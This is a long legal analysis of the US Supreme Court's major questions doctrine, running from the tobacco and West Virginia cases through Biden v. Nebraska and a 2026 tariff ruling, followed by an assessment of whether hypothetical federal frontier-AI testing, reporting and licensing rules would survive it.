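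In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Attorney General had threatened to revoke the prescribing rights of doctors who helped terminally ill patients die, even though Oregon law allowed it. He relied on his power to withdraw a doctor's registration when it was "inconsistent with the public interest". The Court doubted that Congress had given a medical judgment to an official with no medical expertise. It was also more suspicious of such an indirect delegation because the country was seriously debating assisted suicide.

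Much of the language that courts now quote comes from *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014). The Clean Air Act requires permits for sources that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Those thresholds suit pollutants such as soot, but even a large building can emit that much carbon dioxide. When EPA concluded that greenhouse gases counted, millions of small sources, including schools and churches, would have needed permits, so EPA raised the threshold to 100,000 tons. The Court held that EPA could not rewrite numbers that Congress had put in the statute. It also wrote that it is skeptical when an agency discovers an "unheralded power" over a significant part of the economy.

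*Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) concerned an eviction ban that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The CDC relied on a 1944 statute that allows measures necessary to stop the spread of disease and gives fumigation and pest extermination as examples. The ban covered at least 80% of the country, including between 6 million and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. The Court used the nearly $50 billion that Congress had provided in emergency rental assistance as a rough measure of the ban's economic impact. Landlords who violated the ban faced fines of up to $250,000 and a year in jail. The Court also noted that no earlier rule under the statute had come close to this size, that landlord-tenant law belongs mainly to the states, and that Congress had extended the ban once and then let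 it lapse. According to *Major Questions Remain About the Major Questions Doctrine*, an analysis by the law firm Hunton, the Court relied on the holdings of *Utility Air* and the tobacco case.

### Gorsuch's list

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Alito, agreed with the majority and wrote separately to explain the doctrine in more detail. He traced it to an 1897 case in which the Court refused to let the Interstate Commerce Commission set railroad rates without clear and direct language from Congress.

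In Gorsuch's account, a question is major when an agency claims power over a matter of great political significance or tries to end a serious national debate. Bills that Congress has considered and rejected are evidence of this. A question can also be major when the agency wants to regulate a significant part of the economy or make private parties spend billions of dollars. The doctrine may also apply when an agency intrudes on an area that traditionally belongs to state law. Gorsuch said the list might not be complete.

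He then listed separate clues for deciding whether Congress had clearly authorized the action. He said courts should read the provision as part of the whole statute and consider the statute's age and the problem it addressed. They should also consider how the agency has interpreted the statute in the past and whether the action fits the agency's mission and expertise.

Gorsuch's list changes the order of the majority's analysis. Roberts used novelty and lack of expertise to decide whether the question was major, whereas Gorsuch considers them only after deciding that it is. Suppose an agency has issued the same kind of expensive rule for fifty years. Under Roberts's approach, that history is a good reason to treat the case as ordinary, but under Gorsuch's, the cost alone could make the question major, and the agency would have to prove clear authorization with its history as part of the evidence.

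### Kagan's dissent

Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Breyer and Sotomayor, thought that Congress had already given EPA this power. She wrote that the phrase "best system" was broad but not vague. Unlike other provisions of the act, this one does not limit EPA to "technology". In 1977 Congress required a "technological" system for new sources but left the word out for existing ones.

Kagan also disputed the majority's account of the earlier cases. She argued that the Court had used ordinary interpretation in those cases and had ruled against agencies because they were acting far outside their fields and claiming powers that conflicted with the rest of the statute. The FDA would have had to call cigarettes safe, for example, and EPA had tried to change the numerical thresholds in its own permit law. She saw neither problem when an environmental agency limited pollution from coal plants. In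 *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Court had said that Congress left EPA to decide "whether and how" to regulate power plants' carbon emissions, and that this decision required weighing the country's energy needs.

Justice Kagan also doubted that generation shifting was different in kind. Grid operators buy the cheapest electricity first, so any rule that makes coal plants more expensive to run reduces coal's share. A requirement to capture carbon at the plant would look like a traditional pollution control, yet the Trump administration had concluded that it would almost certainly close every coal plant it covered. Roberts responded in a footnote that there is an obvious difference between a rule that happens to reduce coal's market share and a rule that sets that share and makes plants comply. This distinction fairly describes what made the plan unusual, but it doesn't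 show that the plan was bigger than a conventional rule could be, and size was supposed to be one of the main concerns.

Kagan's evidence on the size of the plan's effects was strong. The industry had beaten the plan's national emissions target without the plan, mainly by shifting generation. The projected $1 trillion loss was a few tenths of one percent of GDP, and EPA had expected benefits of $32 billion to $54 billion by 2030 against costs of $5 billion to $8 billion. The majority did not explain why it considered the gross cost rather than the net benefit.

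The argument about novelty was closer. Kagan pointed to a 2005 mercury rule, also under subsection 111(d), that used cap-and-trade. Roberts answered that EPA had based the mercury cap on what plants could achieve with scrubbers, so trading was only a way to comply. Kagan replied that EPA had made that cap stricter because it knew plants could trade. She also thought that even if the plan was new, Congress had wanted EPA to keep up with new methods, because the best system changes over time.

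Kagan objected to relying on failed bills for much the same reason as Breyer had in the tobacco case, noting that Congress had also failed to pass bills blocking the plan. Gorsuch answered that failed bills help show whether a question is major but do not determine what the statute means. The distinction is real, but it doesn't help an agency that loses because the question was major. Kagan concluded that doctrines like this one appear as "get-out-of-text-free cards" when the text would frustrate the majority's broader goals.

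### Which signs are enough

No Supreme Court majority has held that any one sign is always enough to make a question major. Economic and political significance comes closest, because the Court has never found a major question without it. But the Court has not always demanded clear authorization when it found such significance. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), it called the availability of health insurance tax credits a question of deep economic and political significance, involving billions of dollars a year. The only effect was that the Court interpreted the statute itself instead of deferring to the IRS, and it ruled for the government.

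Novelty is the most likely second requirement. The Court stressed it in the eviction case, *Utility Air*, *West Virginia*, and a 2022 decision that blocked a vaccine-or-test rule for large employers. It is less certain what counts as new. EPA had regulated power plants under Section 111 for decades, so viewed generally, only the method in *West Virginia* was new.

The remaining signs are better understood as supporting evidence that a question is major. The Court was more suspicious of EPA because it relied on a little-used provision, but the FDA lost even though its power over drugs was central to its statute. A lack of expertise counted against the Attorney General in the Oregon case. Kagan would apparently have required a mismatch between the agency's expertise and the subject of its rule, but air pollution permits were within EPA's field in *Utility Air*, and Gorsuch listed other cases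 in which agencies lost on their own subject. Failed bills were important in *West Virginia*, whereas the tobacco majority said it was not relying on Congress's failure to act. Intrusion on state law mattered in the eviction case, and Gorsuch mentioned it in *West Virginia*, but Roberts did not need it to reject the Clean Power Plan.

The Court has not set a dollar threshold or said whether a judge should measure the rule an agency issued or the broadest rule its reading of the statute would allow. Roberts considered both, discussing the planned fall in coal's share of electricity generation to 27% and the possibility that EPA could end coal power completely. The choice can decide a case in which an agency issues a modest rule under a broad reading of its statute.

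### Disagreement in the lower courts

Lower courts have filled these gaps in different ways. Brunstein (2024) found that 114 lower-court cases had cited *West Virginia* by October 1, 2023, and that 38 of them discussed the doctrine. Ritter (2024) described courts and litigants trying to work out what "major" and "clear" mean, which the Supreme Court had not explained. Schmoyer (2024) counted eight agency actions that courts in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had found to raise major questions, and one in the Ninth Circuit on the West Coast. The difference may partly reflect where challengers chose to sue, but Schmoyer also found that courts were generally inconsistent in how they identify a major question.

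Jones's *Major Questions, Minimal Consistency* compares Fifth Circuit decisions and shows that courts have been inconsistent even within one circuit. In a challenge to Nasdaq rules on disclosing the diversity of company boards, a panel required both an unusual claim of power and economic and political significance, and found neither. The full court used the same test in December 2024, found both, and threw out the rules. In 2025 another panel applied a similar test to a regulation that made airlines disclose fees upfront, and found no major question because the Department of Transportation had a long history of such rules.

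Other Fifth Circuit panels have treated a question's significance as enough to make it major. In *Texas v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2023), a panel found a major question mainly because nuclear waste disposal is so important and contested. Jones criticizes the panel for ignoring the commission's argument that it had for nearly fifty years claimed the power to license private storage. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2025 because the challengers were not entitled to seek review, so it did not correct the panel's test.

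*Mayfield v. United States Department of Labor* shows how the looser test works in practice. The Labor Department had raised the minimum salary for the "white collar" overtime exemption from $455 to $684 a week, and the owner of thirteen fast-food restaurants in Austin sued. Judge Elrod (2024) wrote that each of the three circumstances on Gorsuch's list, which only two justices had signed, "independently" triggers the doctrine.

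The department still won. Elrod estimated the rule's impact at $472 million in its first year, too little to count as economically significant compared with the $430 billion at stake in the student debt case and the $1 trillion in *West Virginia*. That comparison doesn't settle where the threshold lies between $472 million and $430 billion, which is more than 900 times as much. The rule affected 1.2 million workers, which the panel considered a small part of the workforce. Elrod also noted that the department had set minimum salaries since 1938, giving weight to history even though the test in the opinion seemed not to require it.

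The restaurant owner had asked the panel to consider the most expensive rule the department could issue under its reading of the statute. Elrod refused, reasoning that the Supreme Court in its recent cases had looked at the rule actually issued. That approach helps agencies with modest rules, but it does not fully account for Roberts's concern about how much further EPA could go.

In *Texas v. Trump* (2025), which upheld a minimum wage for federal contractors, a Fifth Circuit panel took another approach, writing that the doctrine applies only when the statute's language is unclear. Jones points out that this puts the question of clear authorization first. An agency with explicit text could then win without arguing over whether its rule is major.

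### The 2026 tariff decision

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held on February 20 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, but it produced no majority on the major questions doctrine and so did not settle the test. Roberts relied partly on the doctrine, but only Gorsuch and Justice Barrett joined those sections of his opinion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Kagan, Sotomayor and Justice Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation.

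In *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, published in Notice & Comment, Max Sarinsky nevertheless finds a majority view by counting votes across the opinions. Roberts emphasized in his section that no president had used the statute for tariffs before, that the claimed power would transform the president's role, and that the power was vastly significant. Kagan's group appeared to reject any special demand for clarity. Sarinsky concludes that at least five justices, and probably six, would not apply the doctrine unless a power is unheralded, transformative and significant. Justice Kavanaugh, in a dissent joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, instead suggested that major significance is enough to trigger the doctrine outside foreign affairs. He considered novelty only at the second step, as Gorsuch had in 2022.

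Sarinsky works at an institute that filed a brief asking the Court to clarify the doctrine. The count also depends on combining three justices who use the doctrine with three who seem to reject it. It reasonably predicts how the current justices would vote, but lower courts do not have to follow it as a holding. Other readers found much less agreement. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* describes seven opinions with seven interpretations, and *What Makes a Question Major* (2026) argues that without a clear controlling test, courts will keep falling back on vague common sense and competing intuitions. An agency with a long record of similar rules therefore has a good defense at the Supreme Court, but it could still lose before an appeals panel that treats significance alone as enough to make a question major.

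## Biden v. Nebraska: what counts as clear authorization

The majority in *West Virginia* gave little guidance on how clear an agency's authorization has to be. *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) was a harder case because the government relied on an emergency statute with broad and fairly direct wording. The Supreme Court still held, six to three, that the statute did not let the Secretary of Education cancel roughly $430 billion in student debt.

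### The debt plan and the HEROES Act

In August 2022 the Biden administration announced that it would cancel up to $10,000 of federal student debt for people earning less than $125,000 a year, or $250,000 for a married couple. Borrowers who had received a Pell Grant, which goes to students from poorer families, would get up to $20,000. The White House's *President Biden Announces Student Loan Relief for Borrowers Who Need It Most* (2022) estimated that the plan would help up to 43 million borrowers and leave about 20 million of them with no balance. The Education Department estimated the cost at $379 billion and the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at $400 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates Student Loan Cancellation Policy Under the HEROES Act* (2023).

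The department relied on the Higher Education Relief Opportunities for Students Act of 2003, or HEROES Act. Its waiver provision, codified as *Waiver authority for response to military contingencies and national emergencies*, lets the Secretary "waive or modify any statutory or regulatory provision" that applies to the main student aid programs, as he "deems necessary" in connection with a war, a military operation or a national emergency. He does not have to go case by case or take public comments first, and the power overrides other laws unless they refer specifically to it. The permitted purposes include ensuring that the emergency does not leave borrowers "in a worse position financially" with respect to their loans.

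Congress passed the first version after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and limited it to emergencies caused by terrorism. The 2003 act dropped that limit and passed the House 421 to 1. Capozzi, in *Biden v. Nebraska and the Continued Refinement of the Major Questions Doctrine*, describes a debate mostly about sparing soldiers and their families from debt collectors during their service. But the bill's sponsor said it would also let the Secretary address "issues not yet foreseen". Agencies relying on old statutes can seldom hope for much stronger support in the legislative record.

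Before 2020, education secretaries had used the act for modest relief, such as postponing payments for people in disaster areas. During the pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used it to suspend payments and interest for most federal borrowers. Nobody had used it to cancel loan balances. In January 2021 the general counsel's office at the Education Department concluded that the act did not authorize mass cancellation, but in August 2022 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that it did.

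### The ordinary reading came first

Other legislation already let the Secretary cancel loans in a few situations, such as when a borrower died, became disabled or attended a school that closed. Waiving the duty to repay would have been the simplest way to cancel everyone's debt, but the Court found no specific provision imposing that duty. The department instead waived the conditions for the existing kinds of cancellation, then modified those provisions by adding its own income limits and dollar amounts.

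Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the statute's verbs, "waive" and "modify." The Court had held in *MCI v. AT&T* that to "modify" something is to change it moderately, but the plan turned a few narrow grounds for relief into a program for nearly every borrower. Borrowing a comparison from *MCI*, Roberts wrote that the plan modified the old provisions only in the sense that the French Revolution modified the status of the French nobility. The plan was not a waiver either, because earlier waivers had excused people from particular requirements, such as asking for a leave of absence in writing, whereas this plan added new terms. Reading the two verbs together did not authorize the plan either, because the Secretary could replace what he waived only with modest new terms.

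Justice Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, objected that the majority had read each word of "waive or modify" separately and narrowly. She asked why Congress would let the Secretary abolish a requirement or trim it slightly, but do nothing in between. She also cited a subsection that requires him to publish the terms "to be applied in lieu of" the ones he waives or modifies, which she took to mean that he could write replacements. Roberts read the subsection as only a duty to report changes that other parts of the act allowed.

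Both readings of "waive or modify" are plausible if we look only at the verbs. Kagan better explained how the phrase works as a whole, since a power to waive a rule and state what applies instead is broader than a power to adjust it. On scale, though, Roberts had the stronger point, because the government's reading would let the Secretary delete almost any part of the student aid laws and write a replacement.

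Roberts turned to the major questions doctrine only after rejecting the plan on this ordinary reading, citing the plan's cost, its novelty and the political fight over it. The government had argued that the doctrine should not apply to benefits, because they do not restrict anyone's conduct. Roberts answered that control of spending is among Congress's most important powers. He then found no clear authorization for the plan, for much the same reasons he had already given.

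### Why the order matters

Kagan suggested that the majority used the doctrine because normal interpretation could not support its result. Roberts replied in a footnote, quoted in Davis Polk's *Biden v. Nebraska and the major questions doctrine*, that "the statutory text alone precludes the Secretary's program" and that the Court often gives more than one ground for a decision. Wurman (2024), in *Importance and Interpretive Questions*, describes the doctrine as at least an alternative holding in the case. Lower courts normally follow alternative holdings, so the government cannot dismiss that part of the opinion as a passing remark.

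The majority in *Nebraska* examined the statute's text at length before applying the doctrine. If the agency had the worse reading of the statute, the decision does not establish what happens to an agency with the better one. Capozzi therefore treats the required degree of clarity as an open question. Deacon and Litman (2023), in *The New Major Questions Doctrine*, describe two possibilities. A court might require only that the statute be unambiguous in the normal sense, or it might require words that specifically grant the disputed power, so that even a broad and perfectly clear statute would fail. They think *West Virginia* probably fits the stricter version, because the majority barely examined the text once it had found a major question.

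The order of analysis can also affect how a judge reads the statute. Wurman warns that a court that starts with a rule's importance may too easily find ambiguity where a closer reading might have produced a clear answer. An agency defending an AI rule would therefore want the court to begin with the statute, as Roberts did in *Nebraska*. It would want to show that its reading is the best one before the court considers the size of the industry.

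But the two steps are harder to separate than the footnote implies. Roberts took the ordinary meaning of "modify" from *MCI*, and *Deference, Delegation, and Divination* (Griffith and Proctor, 2022) traces the major questions doctrine to that same case. The amount of power the agency was claiming influenced the Court in *MCI*. So the "ordinary" reading in *Nebraska* already included some of the doctrine's skepticism that Congress grants large powers through modest words.

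### Why broad emergency powers were not enough

The HEROES Act gives the Secretary very broad discretion over when to act and which provisions to change. That breadth did not resolve the Court's doubts, because the dispute was over what he may do to those provisions, and the act only lets him "waive" or "modify" them. A statute can let an official decide that an emergency exists without letting him respond however he chooses.

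The act's purpose also left room for doubt. Wurman points out that a borrower whose debt is cancelled is certainly not worse off and is probably better off, and that making people better off is not obviously "necessary" to keep them from becoming worse off. If a borrower owes $9,000 and the pandemic costs her $500 in extra interest, cancelling the $500 would put her back where she was, while cancelling all $9,000 would leave her much better off. The government answered that millions of borrowers risked default when payments resumed, and that the Secretary, who "deems" what is necessary, could choose a remedy large enough to prevent it. That argument is reasonable under the text, but it did not persuade a majority that was looking for a limit on the remedy.

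Roberts also imagined asking the Congress that passed the act whether the Secretary could abolish $430 billion in loans as a pandemic was ending. He could not believe it would have said yes, and he contrasted the nearly unanimous vote for the act with the bitter debate over the plan. Shugerman (2023) writes that Roberts never explained the interpretive basis of the doctrine but implied that it was purposive, meaning that it follows what Congress was trying to achieve. The imagined question supports this view. It is also an odd test, because the Congress of 2003 would presumably have been surprised by a payment pause of more than three years, which the government justified under the same act and the Court did not question.

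The Education Department's expertise did not save the plan either. When Kagan argued that student loans were clearly within the department's field, Roberts replied that a decision of this kind belonged to the congressional committees that control spending. A court could give a similar answer to an AI agency with excellent technical staff.

### Three accounts of the doctrine

The justices who apply the doctrine do not agree on why it exists, and the reason affects how much clarity they want.

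Justice Gorsuch treats the major questions doctrine as a clear-statement rule that protects the separation of powers. He did not write separately in *Nebraska*, but he had explained his view in two opinions in 2022. He argues that the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, where a bill needs broad support to pass, while an agency rule may reflect only the wishes of the party that holds the presidency. Courts already require clear language before reading a statute to apply retroactively or to override a government's immunity from suit. Gorsuch thinks they should also require it before letting an agency make a decision that belongs to Congress.

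A clear-statement rule can override the natural reading of a statute. Deacon and Litman give the example of a law requiring all "employers" to pay a minimum wage. State governments are employers in ordinary English, but under a clear-statement rule that protects the states, a court would exempt them unless the law plainly included them. Such rules can also vary in strength, as Justice Kavanaugh's opinions show. As an appeals judge in 2017, he wrote that Congress must "clearly" authorize a major agency rule. In 2019, after joining the Supreme Court, he described a requirement that Congress act "expressly and specifically". Wurman treats these as two different doctrines, because a statute can be clear without being specific.

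Justice Barrett joined the majority in *Nebraska* but wrote separately to defend the doctrine as a way of reading text in context, where the importance of a power is evidence of what Congress meant. She accepted that a strong clear-statement rule is hard to reconcile with her textualism, which looks for the meaning a reasonable reader would find in the words. She wrote that such a rule "loads the dice" because a plausible reading against the agency wins even when the agency's reading is better.

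Barrett's main example is a parent who hires a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an out-of-town amusement park for two days of rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. The trip fits the literal instruction, but most people would think the babysitter had gone too far, because they would understand the parent to mean a movie or some ice cream. Barrett added that other facts could change the answer. The parent might have left tickets to the park on the counter or set aside $2,000 for entertainment. The babysitter might be a grandparent, or might have taken the children on similar trips before. None of these facts expressly authorizes the trip, but each makes the broad reading more reasonable.

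For an agency, a history of similar rules is the equivalent of the history of trips, and money that Congress appropriated for the work might be the equivalent of the $2,000. Barrett's approach therefore allows more ways to show authorization. Capozzi doubts that this would often change the result, since she still begins with skepticism and still looks for either specific words or convincing context. Barrett's votes so far support Capozzi's view, because she sided with Gorsuch in both *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*. Their approaches would diverge only if a statute delegated a large power in broad but plain words.

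Justice Kagan thinks the doctrine departs from the text. In *Nebraska* she wrote that Congress had deliberately given the Secretary broad emergency power because it could not know what the next emergency would require. In her view, a court that demands more detail overrides that choice. She sees no reason to read a broad statute narrowly when the agency is doing the job Congress assigned it.

Roberts's opinions combine Gorsuch's concern for the separation of powers with Barrett's appeal to common sense. Piatt and Morgan, in *The Three Major Questions Doctrines*, call this a hybrid approach and note that, of the three accounts that accept the doctrine, only this one has won a majority. The justices restated their positions in the 2026 tariff case but did not settle the disagreement.

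### The main criticisms

The Cato Institute pointed to a list of more than three dozen full-length law review articles about the doctrine written after *West Virginia*. Most of the academic criticism concerns whether the doctrine can be justified as interpretation, as constitutional law, or at all.

Deacon and Litman argue that the doctrine is inconsistent with textualism because of when the Court measures importance. A textualist asks what words meant when Congress passed them, so the doctrine should depend on what seemed important then. In the recent cases, the Court has instead looked at present costs and controversy. For example, the pandemic eviction ban rested on a 1944 statute, but the Court measured the ban's importance by rents, tenants and politics in 2021. Deacon and Litman make the same point in answer to Barrett, arguing that a dispute that began in 2022 cannot be part of the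 context in which Congress wrote a law in 2003.

They also see a practical danger. If controversy makes a question major, opponents of a rule can weaken the statute behind it by creating more controversy, without winning a vote in Congress. This criticism has some force for AI. A testing rule that nobody noticed could be lawful, but the same rule could fail after a year of campaigning against it, even though the statute had not changed.

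Gorsuch's constitutional justification also has problems. The nondelegation doctrine limits how much discretion Congress can give an agency. Deacon and Litman imagine Congress amending the workplace safety law to say that the agency may require vaccines when it finds a grave danger. The amendment would satisfy the major questions doctrine because it mentions vaccines. But the agency would have just as much discretion as before to decide when a danger is grave, so if the original law delegated too much power, the amended law would too.

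Mila Sohoni, whom Wurman quotes, similarly objects that the Court changed how judges review agency action without admitting a break with its earlier cases, leaving "deep conceptual uncertainty" about what it was doing. Deacon and Litman also report her suggestion that the cases enforce the idea that only Congress may delegate lawmaking power. On that view, the agency's fault is taking a power that Congress never gave it, regardless of how much discretion the power involves. This fits the results better than Gorsuch's account does, but it does not explain why an important power needs clearer words than an unimportant one, since an agency may not take either without authorization from Congress.

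Critics of the doctrine include people who do not favor more regulation. Law & Liberty's *Major Problems with Major Questions* argues that textualists should reject the doctrine as a pragmatic invention of Justice Breyer's that can put consequences ahead of text. The California Law Review article *The Major Questions Doctrine* argues that the Court's reasons for the doctrine fail even on their own terms.

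### Wurman's defense

Wurman accepts much of this criticism and defends a narrower doctrine. He argues that when a statute is ambiguous, the importance of the claimed power is a good reason to choose the narrower reading, because people usually speak clearly when they hand over important decisions. Like Barrett, he bases the argument on language rather than a constitutional value. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, similarly defended Barrett's examples as ordinary textualist interpretation.

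His best evidence is a survey of congressional staff who draft legislation, which Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman published in 2013. They asked which ambiguities or gaps drafters intend agencies to fill. Of the respondents, 99% chose implementation details and 93% chose matters within the agency's expertise. Only 28% chose major policy questions, 33% chose questions of major political significance and 38% chose questions of major economic significance.

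Ronald Levin, a critic of the doctrine, replied that nearly a third of the drafters did expect agencies to settle major policy questions, and that the survey never defined "major". Wurman answered that a presumption in favor of delegation would have even less support, since it would rest on that same third. The numbers do favor Wurman's side. But they describe how staff thought about drafting in the early 2010s, so they are much weaker evidence of what Congress meant when it passed an emergency law in 1950 or a consumer law in 1914.

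Wurman's other argument comes from the philosophy of language. People are slower to say that they "know" something when a mistake would have serious consequences. A reader might therefore find a phrase clear enough to support a routine rule but not one affecting millions of people. Wurman acknowledges that experiments on this have had mixed results. In some, higher stakes led people to look for more evidence but did not change their judgment when the evidence stayed the same.

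High stakes could equally be a reason to hesitate before ruling against the agency, because people may get hurt if a court wrongly strikes down a safety rule. Wurman replies that agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, so the burden of proof should fall on the agency. That is a sound principle of administrative law, but relying on it means that the argument from language is not sufficient by itself.

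The defense is strongest for ambiguous statutes, as Wurman acknowledges. He agrees that Congress often delegates important questions in broad language. A broad phrase can have a clear meaning. "Any vehicle," for example, clearly covers a truck. To strike down rules that fall within broad but clear language, the Court needs a different justification, and so far only Gorsuch has offered one.

### A worked example: safety standards for products

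Piatt and Morgan compare the accounts using two invented statutes. The first lets the Education Secretary take "all necessary action" to help people harmed by an emergency, and the second explicitly lets him forgive student loans. They expect the second to satisfy everyone. Under the first, they think Gorsuch would probably reject loan cancellation, Barrett would probably find it authorized but might still object under the nondelegation doctrine, and Roberts is hard to predict.

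The same method applies to AI. Suppose a 1972 law lets a commission set "safety standards for products that it finds necessary to prevent injury". The commission has used the law for cribs, lawnmowers and space heaters, and has often required manufacturers to test a product before selling it. It now orders every developer of a frontier model to test, before release, whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Assume a court has already decided that the order raises a major question.

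The commission first has to win on an ordinary reading of the statute, or it will lose as the Education Department did. It must show that a model is a "product" even when customers use it over the internet, that a duty to test counts as a "standard", and that "injury" includes harm that one person does to another using the product. Suppose its argument is slightly stronger than the other side's on all three points.

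Under Gorsuch's account, the commission would probably still lose. Congress clearly gave it power to set standards but did not clearly authorize this use of that power. The law is old, Congress was thinking of household accidents when it passed it, and the word "necessary" is too broad to identify any particular requirement. Gorsuch would want words closer to the disputed duty, such as a clause allowing tests of computer programs.

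The commission has a real chance of winning under Barrett's approach. Its history of requiring tests before sale resembles the babysitter's earlier trips, and testing is a fairly ordinary requirement for a safety agency. She might be more troubled by the move from defective heaters to the deliberate misuse of software. If the commission also claimed the power to block a model's release until officials approved it, the rule would much more closely resemble the weekend at the amusement park.

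Kagan would probably uphold the duty. She would see "necessary" as a deliberate choice to let the commission respond to new products, and preventing injury as the commission's central task.

In Wurman's view, the result would depend on which word was in dispute. "Necessary" is broad but not ambiguous, so the rule's importance would not count against the commission there. Whether an online model is a "product" is ambiguous, so on that question the rule's importance would favor the developer. This suggests that the commission's greatest weakness is the word "product," and that a statute mentioning software or services would put it in a stronger position.

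The commission should prepare for Roberts's approach, since lower courts must follow his majority opinions. *Nebraska* shows that discretion to decide what is "necessary" does not add to the tools a statute provides. The commission's best argument would be that it is using the same tool as before, because Congress let it set standards, it has always included tests in them, and it is now applying a test to a new product. The argument's success depends on how much a court thinks the new product changes the nature of the power.

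## Whether frontier AI rules would raise a major question

The product safety example assumed that a court had already found a major question. With a real AI rule, the two sides would first argue over whether there was one. The doctrine concerns the power an agency claims, and an agency can issue a minor rule about AI even though few judges would deny that the technology has vast economic and political significance.

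### Three measures of significance

A court could judge whether a frontier AI rule raises a major question by the importance of the technology, the cost of the rule, or the scope of the power the agency would gain under its reading of the statute. The Supreme Court has used all three measures and has never chosen among them. *The Major Questions Doctrine* observes that the doctrine has no precise definition, and the lack of a settled measure is one example.

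In the tobacco case, the majority considered the industry's importance, citing a statute in which Congress had called tobacco one of the country's greatest basic industries. In the student debt case, the Court looked mainly at what the plan would cost. In the eviction case, it also considered how far the government's reading of the statute would extend the CDC's power. The majority asked whether the CDC, if it could ban evictions, could also order free grocery delivery for the sick or free high-speed internet for people working from home. Nobody had proposed either, but the government's reading seemed to allow both.

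The Supreme Court's decisions don't support treating every binding rule on frontier developers as a major question just because the technology is important. On that view, even a duty to file a one-page form would raise one. In January 2022, on the same day it blocked the vaccine-or-test rule for large employers, the Court allowed the government to require vaccination for about 10 million workers at health facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money. Health care is more than a sixth of the US economy, and the requirement was very controversial, yet the majority did not apply the doctrine. It noted that the government had long attached health and safety conditions to this funding.

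Agencies would prefer a court to measure a rule's cost, as the Fifth Circuit did in the overtime case. They are most at risk when a court measures the reach of their reading of the statute, because old statutes use broad words and a good lawyer can nearly always think of an alarming rule they would permit. A court that measures reach should at least check whether the rest of the statute would rule out the alarming example.

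### A cheap rule for an expensive industry

The reporting rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) shows how much these measures can differ. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all well-resourced technology companies. It expected the new respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on compliance, which is about 333 hours per company if there are 15, or the work of two and a half full-time employees. Even at $1,000 an hour, a rate for expensive lawyers, compliance would cost $5 million a year.

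By contrast, according to plans Fortune reported in October 2026, capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 adds up to as much as $740 billion, much of it for AI data centers. That is well above the $430 billion at stake in the student debt case, while $5 million is about 1% of the $472 million that the Fifth Circuit considered too little in the overtime case. A court could therefore find the same rule's economic stakes enormous or trivial, depending on which figure it used.

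The 5,000-hour estimate may be too low. Each quarter, a company would email BIS to say whether it had trained or planned to train a model above the threshold, or had acquired a large enough computing cluster. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would have to cover training plans, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and safety test results, but BIS could add others. BIS made the estimate when virtually no model in use exceeded the threshold, and it expected the number of companies to grow. The estimate also excludes the harm from a leak of the information, which BIS called extremely sensitive. But even at fifty times the estimate, the burden would be $250 million at the same hourly rate, about half the cost of the overtime rule.

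A challenger would therefore do better to argue that the power BIS claimed is too broad. BIS argued that it needed the reports because makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were starting to use AI models. The same reasoning would justify quarterly reports on almost any technology that the military's suppliers buy. BIS also wrote that the reports would help it decide whether "action is needed" to make the defense industry's products safe, and a judge might ask what action BIS had in mind.

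The government has a good answer to this, which is that a power to ask questions, however many, does not let an agency stop a training run or delay a release. If BIS later ordered a company to change its model, the company could challenge that order, and BIS would have to identify legal authority for it. Because a reporting rule can affect the economy only through the reporting it requires, the rule's cost is a better measure of its economic significance than the size of the industry.

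### How the signs apply to the sample rules

Suppose the FTC issues the safety-practice rule and BIS issues the other three sample rules. The licensing rule would almost certainly raise a major question, and the reporting rule probably would not. The cloud identification rule is closer to the reporting rule, and the safety-practice rule could go either way.

The cost of the safety-practice rule depends on how much it adds to what developers already do. If 15 developers each spent an extra $20 million a year on testing and security, the total would be $300 million, less than the cost of the overtime rule. Licensing could cost far more because it would delay releases. If approval takes 90 days and a new model would earn $20 billion a year, the wait holds up about $4.9 billion in sales for one developer. Some of those sales would still come later, and the developer could keep selling its older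 model in the meantime. But with several developers and several releases a year, the total would soon be more than a court could call small. The cloud identification rule would reach more companies than the reporting rule, since many businesses rent out computing power, but checking a customer's identity is fairly cheap, and banks do it every day.

Political significance also counts most heavily against licensing. How much the government should control AI development is one of the main policy disputes of 2026, and the licensing rule would settle much of it, while the safety-practice rule would settle part. One president ordered the reporting rule and the next revoked the order. This gives a challenger weak evidence that the reporting rule is controversial too, because a change of president ends many minor policies.

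Novelty is harder to judge. BIS has long run a program of industrial surveys, and in January 2024 it used a mandatory survey to collect much the same information from AI companies. But its surveys usually cover topics such as employment, supply chains and finances. Requiring quarterly reports on a product's safety for as long as the company remains above the threshold goes further. A court would find the power old if it defined it as "collecting information from industry", but new if it defined it as "monitoring AI safety". The first definition is fairer because it describes what BIS would be doing.

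The cloud rule has a similar history. Sanctions rules already require American companies to keep records and report certain dealings with foreigners, though these duties usually concern countries or people the government has named. The FTC has often ordered a company to adopt a security program after accusing it of breaking the law, but it would be new for the FTC to tell a whole industry how to test its products before accusing anyone.

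Licensing has no close precedent in software. The nearest may be the State Department's requirement in the 1990s that people get a license to export encryption software. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe how a researcher named Bernstein challenged the requirement after writing an encryption program. He argued that it restricted his speech, and a district court agreed that software could be protected expression. That requirement covered only exports of one kind of program, while the licensing rule would cover every frontier model, including those that never leave the country.

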